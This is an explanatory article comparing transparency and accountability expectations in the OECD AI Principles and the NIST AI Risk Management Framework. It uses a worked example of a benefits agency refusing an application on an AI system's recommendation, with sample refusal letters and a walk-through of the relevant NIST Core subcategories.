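# Transparency obligations under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the OECD AI Principles

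## Two voluntary frameworks and the people they address

The OECD AI Principles and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework are voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The Principles come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Their transparency expectations cover who should receive information about an AI system, what it should include and when it should arrive.

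Suppose a person applies for a public benefit. An official enters the application into an AI system that the agency rents over the internet, the system recommends refusal, and the official refuses the application. What should the applicant, the official and the agency each learn about the system, and who should tell them?

The two texts suggest that the agency should tell the applicant that an AI system played a part, what weighed against the application and how to contest the result. They also suggest that the official needs to know what the recommendation means and where the system tends to go wrong, and that the agency needs the system's intended uses, test results and limits from its supplier so that it can pass them on. Both texts leave the level of detail to context.

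### Origins and legal standing

The Principles form the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out its scope. An OECD committee on digital policy turned their work into a draft, which the OECD Council adopted at ministerial level in May 2019. The Council has since revised it twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. In May 2024 it made broader changes, partly to clarify what information those responsible for AI systems should provide.

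AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first signatories as the 36 countries then in the OECD plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had joined by December 2023, according to a document on the Austrian Federal Chancellery's website, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. The OECD's overview page, *AI principles*, also reports over 1,000 government policy initiatives in line with the Principles across more than 70 jurisdictions by May 2023. That figure measures the Principles' reach among policymakers and is not evidence that any company tells its customers more than it did before.

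Only governments adhere to the Recommendation, which recommends that they promote and implement the Principles. It also calls on everyone with an active part in an AI system's lifecycle to do the same, according to their role. This includes, for example, a company that sells AI software to a benefits agency.

A Decision of the OECD Council is legally binding on all member countries except those that abstained, whereas a Recommendation is a political commitment that the OECD expects adherents to "do their best" to implement. The United States, as a member country, has made this commitment. An American applicant could remind a legislator of it, but could not win a case based on the Recommendation alone.

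The US Congress directed NIST in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to produce a resource for managing the risks of AI. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The drafting took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's project web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST is now revising the document.

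The NIST framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It has no equivalent of governments' adherence to the OECD Principles. NIST expressly allows organisations to select some categories of the framework and leave others, and to decide how much risk they will accept where no law or sector rule sets the limit. Two suppliers can therefore both truthfully say that they use the framework when one has documented its system from design to retirement and the other has adopted a handful of internal policies, so a buyer still has to ask what a supplier did.

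The transparency "obligations" under these two texts are therefore expectations, which become enforceable duties only where a law or contract makes them so. Laws and contracts do this often enough to matter, and NIST tells organisations to follow the existing disclosure requirements in their sector.

A recent change in terminology makes the NIST framework a little harder to find. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but the framework's own pages still use "AI". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some other agencies were still using the old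 term in December.

### AI actors, affected persons and the lifecycle

Both texts attach their expectations to "AI actors". The OECD defines these as the people and organisations that play an active role in the AI system lifecycle, including those that only deploy or operate a system. The lifecycle has seven phases:

1. planning and design
2. collecting and processing data
3. building a model, or adapting an existing one to a specific task
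4. testing, evaluation, verification and validation
5. making the system available for use, or deploying it
6. operation and monitoring
7. retirement.

The phases often repeat, and they need not come in this order. An agency that notices strange refusals six months after launch may send the system back for testing or retire it immediately. The phases matter for transparency because what is known about the system changes from one to the next. During planning, there is a purpose and a set of assumptions. Error rates are available only after testing, and complaints only after people start using the system.

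A developer is an organisation that builds or trains a model or system. A deployer uses a system in its own work or product. The benefits agency is a deployer, and the official who reads the system's recommendations operates the system on the agency's behalf. An affected person is anyone the output affects, whether or not they use the system. The applicant in the example is an affected person who never used the system and only received a letter.

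NIST and the OECD classify the people affected by AI systems differently, although NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) quotes the OECD definition of an AI actor. NIST's *Audience* (2023) uses the term more broadly. It describes a primary audience of those who perform or manage the design, development, deployment, evaluation and use of AI systems. A separate audience informs the primary one and includes researchers, advocacy groups, end users and the people whom a system may affect. NIST calls the members of both audiences AI actors. The OECD classes affected people as "stakeholders", a broader group that includes AI actors.

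So the refused applicant is an AI actor in NIST's usage but not in the OECD's. NIST presumably does not expect benefit applicants to manage the risks of the agency's software, but the OECD's narrower sense is more useful for working out who owes information to whom, because it separates the people who run a system from the people who live with its results. The official belongs to both groups. The official operates the system, and so is an AI actor who has to account for the refusal, but also relies on its output and depends on others to learn what that output is worth.

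### A supply chain with five links

The agency in the example uses a hosted AI service, which runs on the supplier's computers. The agency reaches it over the internet and never holds the model. Several organisations may stand between the people who trained the model and the person who receives the letter. A simple version of this chain has five links.

| Link | Part in the system | Knows at first hand | Needs from others |
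|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains a general-purpose language model | Training data, test results, weaknesses found in testing | How customers use the model |
| Cloud host | Runs the model and provides access to it | Which version ran, and when; outages | Notice of new versions and their requirements |
| Application vendor | Builds a benefits-assessment product on the model | The instructions and documents it added; tests of the whole product | The model's limits; the agency's rules and typical cases |
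| Agency | Buys the product and decides applications with it | Decisions, complaints, cases where officials overruled the system | Intended uses, error rates, notice of changes |
| Citizen | Applies and receives the decision | Own circumstances, including facts the system got wrong | The part AI played, the main reasons, the way to contest them |

The citizen usually deals only with the agency. Information from the model developer that is relevant to the refusal must pass through two or three other organisations, each of which may shorten, misread or withhold it. NIST describes several ways this goes wrong. A developer may not reveal how it measured risk, or may have used measures that do not fit the deployer's. A deployer may not recognise that its use of the system carries risks the developer did not consider. Developers also often do not know how customers will use a system. For example,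 a developer whose model scores very well on general reading tests may not know that an agency is applying it to handwritten medical letters.

The links are roles, and one company may hold several of them. A large technology firm can train a model, host it and sell the finished benefits product, which leaves the agency with a single supplier to question under one contract. An organisation's role also changes with what it does. If the vendor trains the model further on old benefit cases, it becomes a developer as well, because it has adapted an existing model, which the OECD places in the same phase as building one. If the agency's own programmers build the tool directly on the hosted model, the agency takes on the vendor's role and its share of the explaining. Contract labels are a poor guide to these roles, so it is safer to ask who chose the data, who set the instructions, who ran the tests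 and who made the decision about the person.

Even then, it is not always clear who is responsible for what. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems and harm from their malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the results, lists a clearer allocation of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users as one of the tasks for future work. If the benefits system malfunctions and wrongly refuses people for a week, the agency may well find that nobody decided in advance who must warn whom.

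### What the five main terms mean

Much confusion in this field comes from terms that sound interchangeable, and the OECD and NIST group these terms differently. The OECD puts transparency and explainability in one principle and accountability, which includes traceability, in another. NIST pairs accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability.

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the individuals interacting with it, even if they do not realise that they are doing so. An example is a line in the refusal letter stating that an AI system assessed the application. The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, uses the term for this kind of notice and for an understanding of how a system works and how its makers trained it, but generally not for disclosure of source code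 or proprietary datasets. NIST's definition may not cover the applicant, because the official interacted with the system and it is debatable whether the applicant did. NIST partly addresses this by adding that people often need transparency to obtain redress for incorrect outputs, but the OECD's wording covers affected people directly.

NIST uses "explainability" to mean how a system reached its output, and "interpretability" to mean why it produced that output and what the output means for the person using it. If the benefits tool gives each application a score, an explanation would be "The tool compares declared income with bank deposits and raises the score as the gap widens." An interpretation would be "This score is high because one deposit in March does not match the declared income, and a high score means that someone should check."

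The OECD has no separate principle for interpretability and uses "explainability" to cover everything that helps affected people understand an outcome. It suggests that an explanation might give the main factors in a decision or show why a similar-looking case came out differently. NIST uses the word more narrowly, so a vendor that promises explainability in NIST's sense could give a buyer an accurate technical description of its scoring method that doesn't help a rejected applicant understand the refusal.

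Traceability means keeping a record of the data, processes and decisions behind a system so that someone can examine its outputs later. In the example, this would be a log of the model version, the documents the official submitted, the score and the official's final decision. The OECD explicitly asks for traceability, and in 2024 it moved the passage to the principle on accountability. NIST does not list traceability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, though its advice on documentation and on recording the origin of training data partly overlaps with it. A system can be traceable without being open to the public, because an auditor can still request a confidential log.

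Accountability means being answerable for how a system works and for its outcomes, according to one's role. NIST treats transparency as a precondition for it and notes that the relationship between risk and accountability varies across cultures, sectors and legal systems. The OECD's commentary *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes accountability from responsibility, which can refer simply to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and from liability, which refers to adverse legal consequences. An accountable organisation can give reasons for what it did and acts to prevent a repetition. If the refusal was based on a misread bank statement, the agency shows its records, corrects the decision and changes its procedure, and the vendor answers for the fault in its product. Whether either owes the applicant money is a question of liability and depends on the country's law.

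## The OECD transparency principle

Principle 1.3 is the part of the OECD Recommendation that matters most to the refused applicant. AI actors should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure", and to that end they should provide information for four purposes:

1. to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including what the systems can and cannot do
2. to make stakeholders aware that they are interacting with an AI system, including at work
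3. to enable those affected by a system to understand its output
4. to enable those adversely affected by a system to challenge its output.

The later items on the list are for fewer people. General understanding is for everyone, and awareness is for any stakeholder, including both officials and applicants. An explanation of the output is for anyone it affects, whether they won or lost, but only those who lost need the means to challenge it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, points out that people may also want to check that a favourable decision is lawful and accurate. For example, an agency that pays a benefit by mistake may later want the money back.

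### Which qualifiers apply to which purpose

Under the sentence that introduces the list, the information should be "meaningful", "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". Because these three qualifiers come before the list, they apply to all four purposes. A fourth, "where feasible and useful", appears in the third purpose and applies only there.

The Recommendation does not define "meaningful". *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data* (Brian Nougrères, 2023), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, quotes the Spanish Data Protection Agency's interpretation of the word. The agency considers information meaningful if it makes people aware of how an organisation is processing their data and "provides certainty and trust as to the associated results". This is an odd test for a refused applicant, who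 may have good reason to distrust the result. The structure of Principle 1.3 suggests a better test, which is whether the information lets its reader do what the relevant purpose describes. A notice that reassures the applicant but does not help them contest the refusal would fail this test.

The OECD says in its commentary that disclosure should be proportionate to the importance of the interaction, and it cites the significance of the outcome as an example of the context that should shape an explanation. A shop that uses AI to recommend clothing can therefore say much less about the system than an agency that uses AI to deny someone housing assistance.

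"State of art" refers to what current technology allows. It excuses an agency from giving an explanation that no known method could produce, but the excuse weakens as methods improve.

"Where feasible and useful" goes further, because a technically possible explanation may still cost too much or help nobody. The commentary says that making a system explainable may require reducing its variables to a number people can follow, which can make it less accurate. It adds that explanations may compromise privacy or security, and that the extra cost may fall hardest on small firms. These are much stronger reasons for limiting the explanation of an output than for not telling the applicant that an AI system was involved, and the second purpose has no feasibility exception. The commentary is slightly less strict than the Principle here, since it accepts that the spread of AI may make disclosure less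 desirable, effective or feasible in some cases.

### Challenging an output that nobody can explain

Suppose the benefits tool is a large neural network that gives each application a risk score, and neither the vendor nor the agency can say why a particular application scored 82. Explaining the score may not be feasible, in which case the third purpose requires nothing more. But the fourth purpose still applies, which raises the question of what the agency can give the applicant, who still wants to challenge the refusal.

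*The explanation dialogues* takes the view that people must understand how a model works and why it reached a decision before they can contest that decision under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If the same were true of Principle 1.3, the fourth purpose (enabling people to challenge an output) would fail whenever the third (enabling them to understand it) did, and listing the two separately would have been pointless.

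*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need not describe the model's internal logic. For instance, an applicant who learns how uncertain the model was about their case could use this to argue that the agency should not have relied on the score, even though the uncertainty does not explain the model's output.

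Explanations can also be unhelpful in a dispute. A common type, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change in the facts that would have changed the result, such as "With an income $300 lower, you would have qualified." This is useful to an applicant who accepts the decision and wants to qualify next time, but much less useful to one who says the agency counted a loan from a sister as wages. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) draws this distinction and finds that counterfactuals and two other common explanation methods are of limited value to people who think a decision is wrong. It identifies incorrect information about the person as one ground for a challenge, and an applicant can spot that kind of error without technical knowledge.

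So the agency can show the applicant which documents the system read, which figures it took from them, how often it errs on similar cases, and which eligibility rule the agency applied. The rule matters because a challenge may concern the justification for a decision as well as its cause. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, adopts a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. For example, "The network produced a score of 82" is at best the start of an explanation, while "The regulations set a limit of $1,500 a month" is part of a justification.

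The official's part in the decision also helps, because in the benefits case the official can give reasons even if the model cannot. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* assumes a fully automated decision for simplicity, but notes that people may use a good prediction in ways that are open to challenge. If the official's only reason was the score, the agency has very little to offer under the fourth purpose. Principle 1.3 does not require the agency to stop using the system, but the obvious remedy is for an official to decide the case again from the documents and give the applicant the reasons for the new decision.

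There is some evidence that access to this kind of material matters. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over algorithms in government benefits, along with how much access to evidence the challengers had and how each dispute ended. It records full access and an outcome of "achieved" for both the Idaho Medicaid case *K.W. v. Armstrong* and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed, and the challengers there had no access. However, Californians locked out of unemployment benefits by a fraud system got the lockouts reversed without access. Cases like these can't show that access caused the successes, since a court or inquiry may be more likely to order disclosure when the case is already strong.

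### What changed between 2019 and 2024

The fourth purpose was not always separate. The table compares the OECD's 2019 text with its 2024 revision.

| Part of Principle 1.3 | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | Information should be meaningful, appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art | No change |
| General understanding | Of AI systems | Adds "including their capabilities and limitations" |
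| Awareness | Of interactions with AI systems, including in the workplace | No change |
| Understanding | Those affected should be able to understand the "outcome" | "Output" replaces "outcome". Adds plain information on the sources of data or input, factors, processes and/or logic, "where feasible and useful" |
| Challenge | Those adversely affected should be able to challenge the outcome on the basis of plain information on the factors and the logic | Those adversely affected should get information that enables them to challenge the output. The text does not specify which information |

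The new reference to capabilities and limitations probably helps the official most. An official who knows that the tool often misreads handwritten medical letters can check those letters before accepting a recommendation. The new reference to data sources helps the applicant, because a wrong figure is often the easiest error for an applicant to prove. The 2024 text also adds "content" to what people may need to understand, alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions. If a language model summarises the case file for the official and leaves out a medical letter, the summary is an output that affects the applicant.

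The largest change is to the right to challenge an AI system's output. Under the 2019 text, people were to base a challenge on information about the factors and logic behind the output. A company whose system was too opaque to explain could argue that no such information existed, and that "state of art" excused it from providing any. The 2024 text removes this argument because it calls for information that enables a challenge, whatever its form.

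The change also has a drawback for applicants. The 2019 text called for giving people who had lost out plain information on the factors and the logic, with no exception for feasibility. The 2024 text moves this information to the third purpose, which entitles more people to it but is subject to the feasibility exception. It also replaces "the factors, and the logic" with a list ending in "and/or logic", and its part on challenges no longer mentions plain language. An agency with a simple, explainable tool could hardly call an explanation infeasible, so its applicants lose little. But a vendor that wants to say less about a moderately complicated system has more room to argue under the 2024 text.

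The switch from "outcome" to "output" could also cause problems. In the benefits case, the system's output is a recommendation, but the outcome that hurts the applicant is the official's refusal. Under a very literal reading, the 2024 text would help the applicant challenge only the recommendation. The OECD's commentary still refers to challenging "the outcome", which is the more sensible reading because few applicants care about the recommendation itself.

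In its report to ministers before the revision, the OECD (2024) found that countries were making progress on Principle 1.3 but that the text could benefit from "some clarifications" on what AI actors should tell three groups: people in general, those affected by a system and those negatively affected by its outputs. The distinction between the last two groups accounts for the separation of the third and fourth purposes. The OECD also said that transparency and explainability were complex to put into practice, although their importance was widely accepted. It does not explain in the report's discussion of the principle why "where feasible and useful" was added, but the concerns about accuracy, privacy and cost in the commentary are a likely explanation.

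### The records behind an answer

An agency can tell an applicant which bank statement its AI system read only if someone recorded it. Principle 1.3 does not mention records, which come under Principle 1.5, on accountability. In 2019, Principle 1.5 was a single sentence making AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

Until 2024, the passage on traceability was in Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. It began "To this end", so the purpose of the records was to keep systems safe. The passage is now in Principle 1.5 and begins with the same words, but there the records support accountability for all the principles, including transparency. The OECD's report to ministers explains that traceability and risk management apply to every values-based principle and every phase of the lifecycle.

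The 2024 version of Principle 1.5 has three parts, each with slightly different qualifiers:

- **Accountability** depends on an actor's role, the context and the state of the art.
- **Traceability** should support "responses to inquiry" as well as analysis of outputs, as appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art.
- **Risk management and responsible business conduct** depend on an actor's role, the context and its "ability to act". Where appropriate they include co-operation with suppliers, users and others.

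In the benefits example, usually only the vendor can repair a fault in how its product reads bank statements. The agency, unlike the vendor, can suspend the product, reopen old refusals and warn applicants. The official can overrule a recommendation but cannot retrain the model. Each should do what it can. The agency cannot answer an applicant's complaint by saying that the fault began with the vendor, because the agency made the decision and can correct it.

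Accountability also involves providing evidence of one's work. The OECD's commentary on Principle 1.5 gives two examples: documenting key decisions throughout the lifecycle, and carrying out or allowing audits "where justified". It does not specify who decides whether an audit is justified.

*Record Sufficiency* argues that nobody can contest a rule, input or authority that was never recorded, but that a sufficient record does not create a right to contest a decision or a procedure for doing so. Similarly, the two principles together call for information that enables a challenge and records that support a reply, but neither establishes an appeal body or sets a deadline for an answer.

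### Two versions of a refusal letter

How would the agency apply the four purposes to the refused claim? A poor notice might read:

> We assessed your application using digital tools, including artificial intelligence. Unfortunately, you do not meet the eligibility criteria. We take care to make fair and accurate decisions. You may have the right to appeal.

This mentions AI, so it partly serves the second purpose, but the applicant cannot tell whether the AI checked the spelling of a name or recommended the refusal. It gives no figures and no rule. The sentence about fairness does not help someone who thinks this particular decision is wrong, and "may have the right to appeal" leaves the applicant to find out whether the right exists.

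A good notice might read:

> We have refused your application because we calculated that your income for March was above the $1,500 monthly limit for one person. An AI system read your documents and recommended that we refuse. A case officer checked the recommendation and made the decision. You told us you earned $1,100, but the system also counted $700 that reached your bank account on 12 March, for a total of $1,800. It took the $700 figure from the bank statement you sent us on 2 April. The system sometimes mistakes loans, refunds and transfers between your own accounts for wages. If the $700 was not wages, or if any other figure is wrong, you have until 30 May to tell us and send anything that shows this, such as a message from the person who paid you. A different case officer will then decide your application again. You can ask us for a copy of everything we used. Our website explains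 what the system does and how often it makes mistakes.

The second paragraph makes the applicant aware of the system and explains what the system and the official each did. The third gives the source of the data, the deciding factor and the rule. The fourth describes the system's limitations next to the instructions for challenging the decision, where the applicant needs them. Most of the general information about the system is on the website, since very few applicants want to read about error rates in a refusal letter. The official needs that information too, preferably in training, before handling a first case.

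If the system produces only an unexplained score, the third paragraph has to change:

> The system gave your application a score of 82 out of 100. It cannot show us what raised the score. Our case officer refused your application because a payment of $700 on 12 March brought your income to $1,800, above the $1,500 limit.

The applicant now knows less about the system but can still dispute the $700. This version works only if the case officer actually looked at the payment. The agency should not invent a reason afterwards to fit the score.

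Claimants of existing benefits ask for much the same things. *Precarious Experiences* (2024) studied people who use the online system for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit. One request was to "show the calculation". Other users complained about message alerts that didn't indicate what the message was about.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces a California hearing decision on CalFresh, the state's food benefit. In June 2020 San Diego County notified a man living alone that his benefits would end on 31 July because his gross monthly income was over the limit for a household of one. According to the hearing decision, this was based on a payment report dated 11 June that showed unemployment benefits of $900 every two weeks. He asked for a hearing in time, so he kept his benefits until the decision, which went in the county's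 favour. A good notice does not make a weak challenge succeed, but in this case it meant both sides could argue about the same income figure.

### Who decides what the context requires

Principle 1.3 does not require an agency to send the good notice. An agency that prefers the poor one can say it considered the context and found a short letter appropriate. The main objection to the principle is that the organisation that decides what to disclose is often the one with the most to lose from disclosure. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* observes that decision makers often have little incentive to give people evidence they could use to challenge a decision.

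Clarke (2019), a privacy consultant and academic, raised a version of the objection within days of the Principles' adoption. Clarke argued that a requirement to "commit to" transparency is weaker than a requirement to deliver it, and that "state of art" excuses organisations whenever the technology is inadequate. Clarke also doubted that the text covered an effective process for correcting errors. The Principles matched only 20 of the 50 principles for responsible AI on Clarke's own list, while the European Commission's ethics guidelines matched 37. The score depends heavily on the list, but the criticisms of wording apply regardless, and the 2024 revision kept both phrases.

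*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) finds that the OECD Principles give development teams limited operational guidance, and that units within one company may interpret a term like transparency differently. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify a "specification gap" in many proposals for disclosing the data behind AI systems: the required disclosures would not achieve the proposals' stated goals. The poor notice has the same problem because it discloses the use of AI without enabling anyone to challenge anything.

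The usual reply is that no fixed list of disclosures could suit every system and every reader. A shopping recommender, a cancer scanner and a tool for assessing benefits claims have little in common, and an auditor needs technical records that most benefits applicants would not understand. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, notes that a good explanation should adapt to its readers' expertise and aims. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) says that too much information makes it harder for users to detect a system's errors. The OECD still avoids a fixed list in its 2026 guidance for companies, which says that its practical examples are not an exhaustive checklist. NIST likewise fits information to the audience.

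This reply is a good argument against one list for all of AI, but a much weaker one for leaving the choice to the discloser, because there are options in between. Brian Nougrères cites two. The Spanish agency lists items that may be relevant to a person, such as the age of the data, the weight of each piece of data in the decision, error rates and whether a qualified human supervises the system, and accepts that the right selection depends on the type of AI. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics instead sets out when an explanation is due. A meaningful explanation should accompany any decision whose effect on a person is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. A benefit refusal that leads to someone losing their home would clearly qualify. A government could also write a fixed list for benefit refusals alone, because the readers and the stakes are similar from case to case.

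The text of Principle 1.3 limits the agency's discretion in some respects. Context can affect how much the agency says and how, but it cannot remove any of the four purposes. So the agency should not hide the use of AI from the applicant, or assume that it owes the applicant nothing more if an explanation is infeasible. It also cannot fairly call information "meaningful" if the applicant cannot use it. The commentary adds that transparency includes clarity about "what information is provided and why", which suggests that an agency whose notice is very brief should at least be ready to defend that choice.

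The agency decides the format, timing and level of detail of the notice. The Recommendation names nobody with the power to overrule the agency, so an applicant who finds the notice lacking in detail has to turn to domestic law. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* describes the national rules that implement the principle as a patchwork.

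## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The NIST framework is mostly about what a vendor and an agency should write down, test and pass on, from the first plan for a system to its retirement. This focus makes it much more detailed than OECD Principle 1.3, which is about what people should be able to do with the information they receive, but it refers less often to people in the refused applicant's position.

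The framework has two parts. Part 1 explains how to think about AI risk and describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is "accountable and transparent". Part 2, the Core, lists outcomes that an organisation can work towards. In a separate online Playbook, NIST suggests actions for each outcome.

### Section 3.4 on accountability and transparency

Section 3.4 of NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) opens by stating that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability presupposes transparency. For example, if nobody can tell which version of a vendor's benefits product misread a bank statement, or who approved that version, the vendor and the agency using it can each blame the other. Transparency does not guarantee accountability, however, since a vendor could publish every detail of a bad product and still refuse to fix it.

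NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one has these faults, especially as it changes over time. NIST is less convincing when it says that transparency increases confidence in a system by helping people understand it. An official who learns that the tool misreads one handwritten letter in five should have less confidence in it, and will probably make better decisions as a result.

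The information covers design decisions, training data, the structure of the model, its intended uses, and decisions about deployment and use, including who made them and when. For NIST, "meaningful" transparency gives access to the appropriate level of information for the stage of the lifecycle and for the reader's role or knowledge. An agency choosing a product needs its intended uses and test results. An official who has worked with the product for a year needs to know what last week's update changed, and an auditor investigating a single refusal needs the log for that day.

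Where the applicant fits in this scheme is as unclear as in NIST's definition of transparency. NIST's example of communication between system and human is a notice to an operator or user about an actual or potential adverse outcome. In the benefits case, the official would receive that notice.

### When to disclose more, and when less

Of the three considerations NIST names that can change how much an organisation discloses, only severity calls for more disclosure. When consequences are severe, "such as when life and liberty are at stake", developers and deployers should consider adjusting their practices "proportionally and proactively". Life and liberty are only examples, so an agency cannot conclude that a benefit refusal falls outside the passage just because it threatens neither. A refusal that causes someone to lose their home is severe on any ordinary reading. "Proactively" suggests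 acting before complaints arrive, for example by sending the figures with the refusal instead of waiting for the applicant to ask.

An organization may reasonably disclose less if it has limited resources or needs to protect proprietary information. A firm with six employees can't produce the documentation that a large cloud company can, and a vendor whose main asset is its scoring method is unlikely to publish that method.

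All three considerations may apply at once. For example, the six-person firm might sell software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. The prisoner's liberty would be at stake, the firm would have little money, and its method would be secret. NIST does not rank the considerations and leaves the firm to weigh them.

For products from outside suppliers, the NIST Playbook suggests testing processes that meet the need for transparency without exposing proprietary algorithms. A benefits vendor that needs to protect its algorithm can keep its scoring method secret and still tell the agency which documents the product reads, what data the vendor tested it on and how often it errs. Sharing most of this takes little extra work, because a competent vendor needs the same information for its own purposes. NIST also wants organisations to resolve trade-offs between the characteristics of trustworthy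 AI in a transparent and justifiable way. An agency could apply the same standard to secrecy and ask the vendor to list what it is withholding and why.

### What happened, how and why

In section 3.5, NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why".

In the benefits case, a log might show what happened: version 4.1 of the product read six documents on 3 April and recommended refusal, and an official accepted the recommendation.

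The distinction is useful because an organisation may be able to answer one question and not another. The agency can keep such a log even for a neural network that nobody can explain. Conversely, a simple set of rules is easy to explain in general, but if the agency kept no record of the documents it fed in, nobody can reconstruct a particular refusal.

NIST suggests managing poor explainability by describing how the system works in terms that suit the reader's role, knowledge and skill. It says poor interpretability can often be addressed by explaining why the system made a particular recommendation. The official who handles claims needs the reasons for recommendations every day, but may need the general description only once, in training.

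### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The Core is the practical part of the framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides four functions into 19 categories, and those into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes an outcome, such as clear roles or a working appeals process.

Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers its policies, division of responsibility and attitude to risk. The other functions can apply to a particular system. Under Map, the organisation works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and responds when something goes wrong.

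NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern and then move to Map, but it allows any order once governance is in place. It also expects them to repeat the process. For instance, the agency may return to Map if complaints show that officials are using the product for a type of claim that nobody had planned for.

Nine subcategories matter most for transparency. NIST also has subcategories on outside suppliers and a separate profile for generative AI.

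### Deciding who keeps which records

GOVERN 1.4 calls for transparent policies, procedures and other controls that establish how the organisation manages risk. In practice, much of this is record-keeping. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on this function, suggests documenting the business reasons for using AI, assumptions and limitations, the training data, alternatives the organisation considered, test results and contact details for the people responsible. These records are mainly for staff, but the chapter also suggests a policy on public disclosure, covering the use of AI as well as material such as audits and test results. For the agency, this policy allows a refusal letter to send applicants to a website for the error rates. It is best to adopt it early, because an agency that first considers publication after a scandal will probably find reasons against it.

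Under GOVERN 2.1, the organisation documents roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risk, and makes them clear to individuals and teams throughout the organisation, so the intended readers are internal. One Playbook action is to separate the management of development from the management of testing. At the vendor, a tester who finds that the product misreads medical letters would then not report to the manager whose launch date depends on a good result. At the agency, the equivalent record should name the person an official can call after noticing the third strange refusal in a week. Applicants never see this document, but they benefit if their complaint quickly reaches someone who can act on it.

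GOVERN 4.2 goes further by asking teams to document the technology's risks and potential impacts and to "communicate about the impacts more broadly". NIST does not specify how broadly, so an agency could satisfy the wording with a public report or a presentation to another department. The Playbook recommends establishing a policy on impact assessments, which NIST says may include the perspectives of operators, users and communities that the system could affect. The subcategory applies to those who develop, deploy or use AI. The agency therefore should not rely entirely on the vendor's assessment, since the vendor may not know that a wrong refusal in this agency's area typically takes four months to reverse.

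### Describing the system's purpose and limits

At the planning stage, MAP 1.1 calls for a record of the system's intended purposes, the laws and norms that apply, the settings in which people will use it, the users and their expectations, the potential impacts, and the underlying assumptions. NIST names no audience for the record, though the team deciding whether to build or buy the system needs it. One action in NIST's *Map* is to identify whether the system will support or replace human decision-making. The vendor of the benefits product would say that the system supports an official, who makes the decision. That answer is worth recording because later evidence may contradict it.

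MAP 2.2 calls for a record of the system's "knowledge limits", meaning when its output is unreliable, and of how people may use and oversee that output. The record should contain enough information to help relevant AI actors make decisions and act on them. In the benefits case, that actor is mainly the official. The Playbook suggests documenting settings and conditions outside the system's intended use. An entry such as "Do not rely on the income figure if the applicant is self-employed" would be useful, whereas "Performance may vary" would be too vague to help anyone.

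The two records also protect the vendor. If the vendor has clearly told the agency that the product cannot read handwriting, the agency will find it harder to blame the vendor when the product fails on handwritten letters.

### Testing the system and its explanations

Under MEASURE 2.8, the organisation examines and documents risks associated with transparency and accountability. One such risk is that officials cannot tell which documents the tool has read. The subcategory refers to risks "as identified in the map function", so testers may never examine a risk that nobody noted during planning, such as applicants being unaware of the AI system.

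NIST does not name the readers of this record either, but the evidence behind it should at least be available to the people who review the system. NIST suggests keeping statistics on how operators use the output, including how often they override it. Suppose the record from MAP 1.1 describes the tool as support for an official's decision, but the statistics show that officials overrule only 3 recommendations in 10,000. Either the tool is extremely accurate or the officials have stopped checking its recommendations, and the agency needs to find out which before it tells another applicant that "a case officer made the decision".

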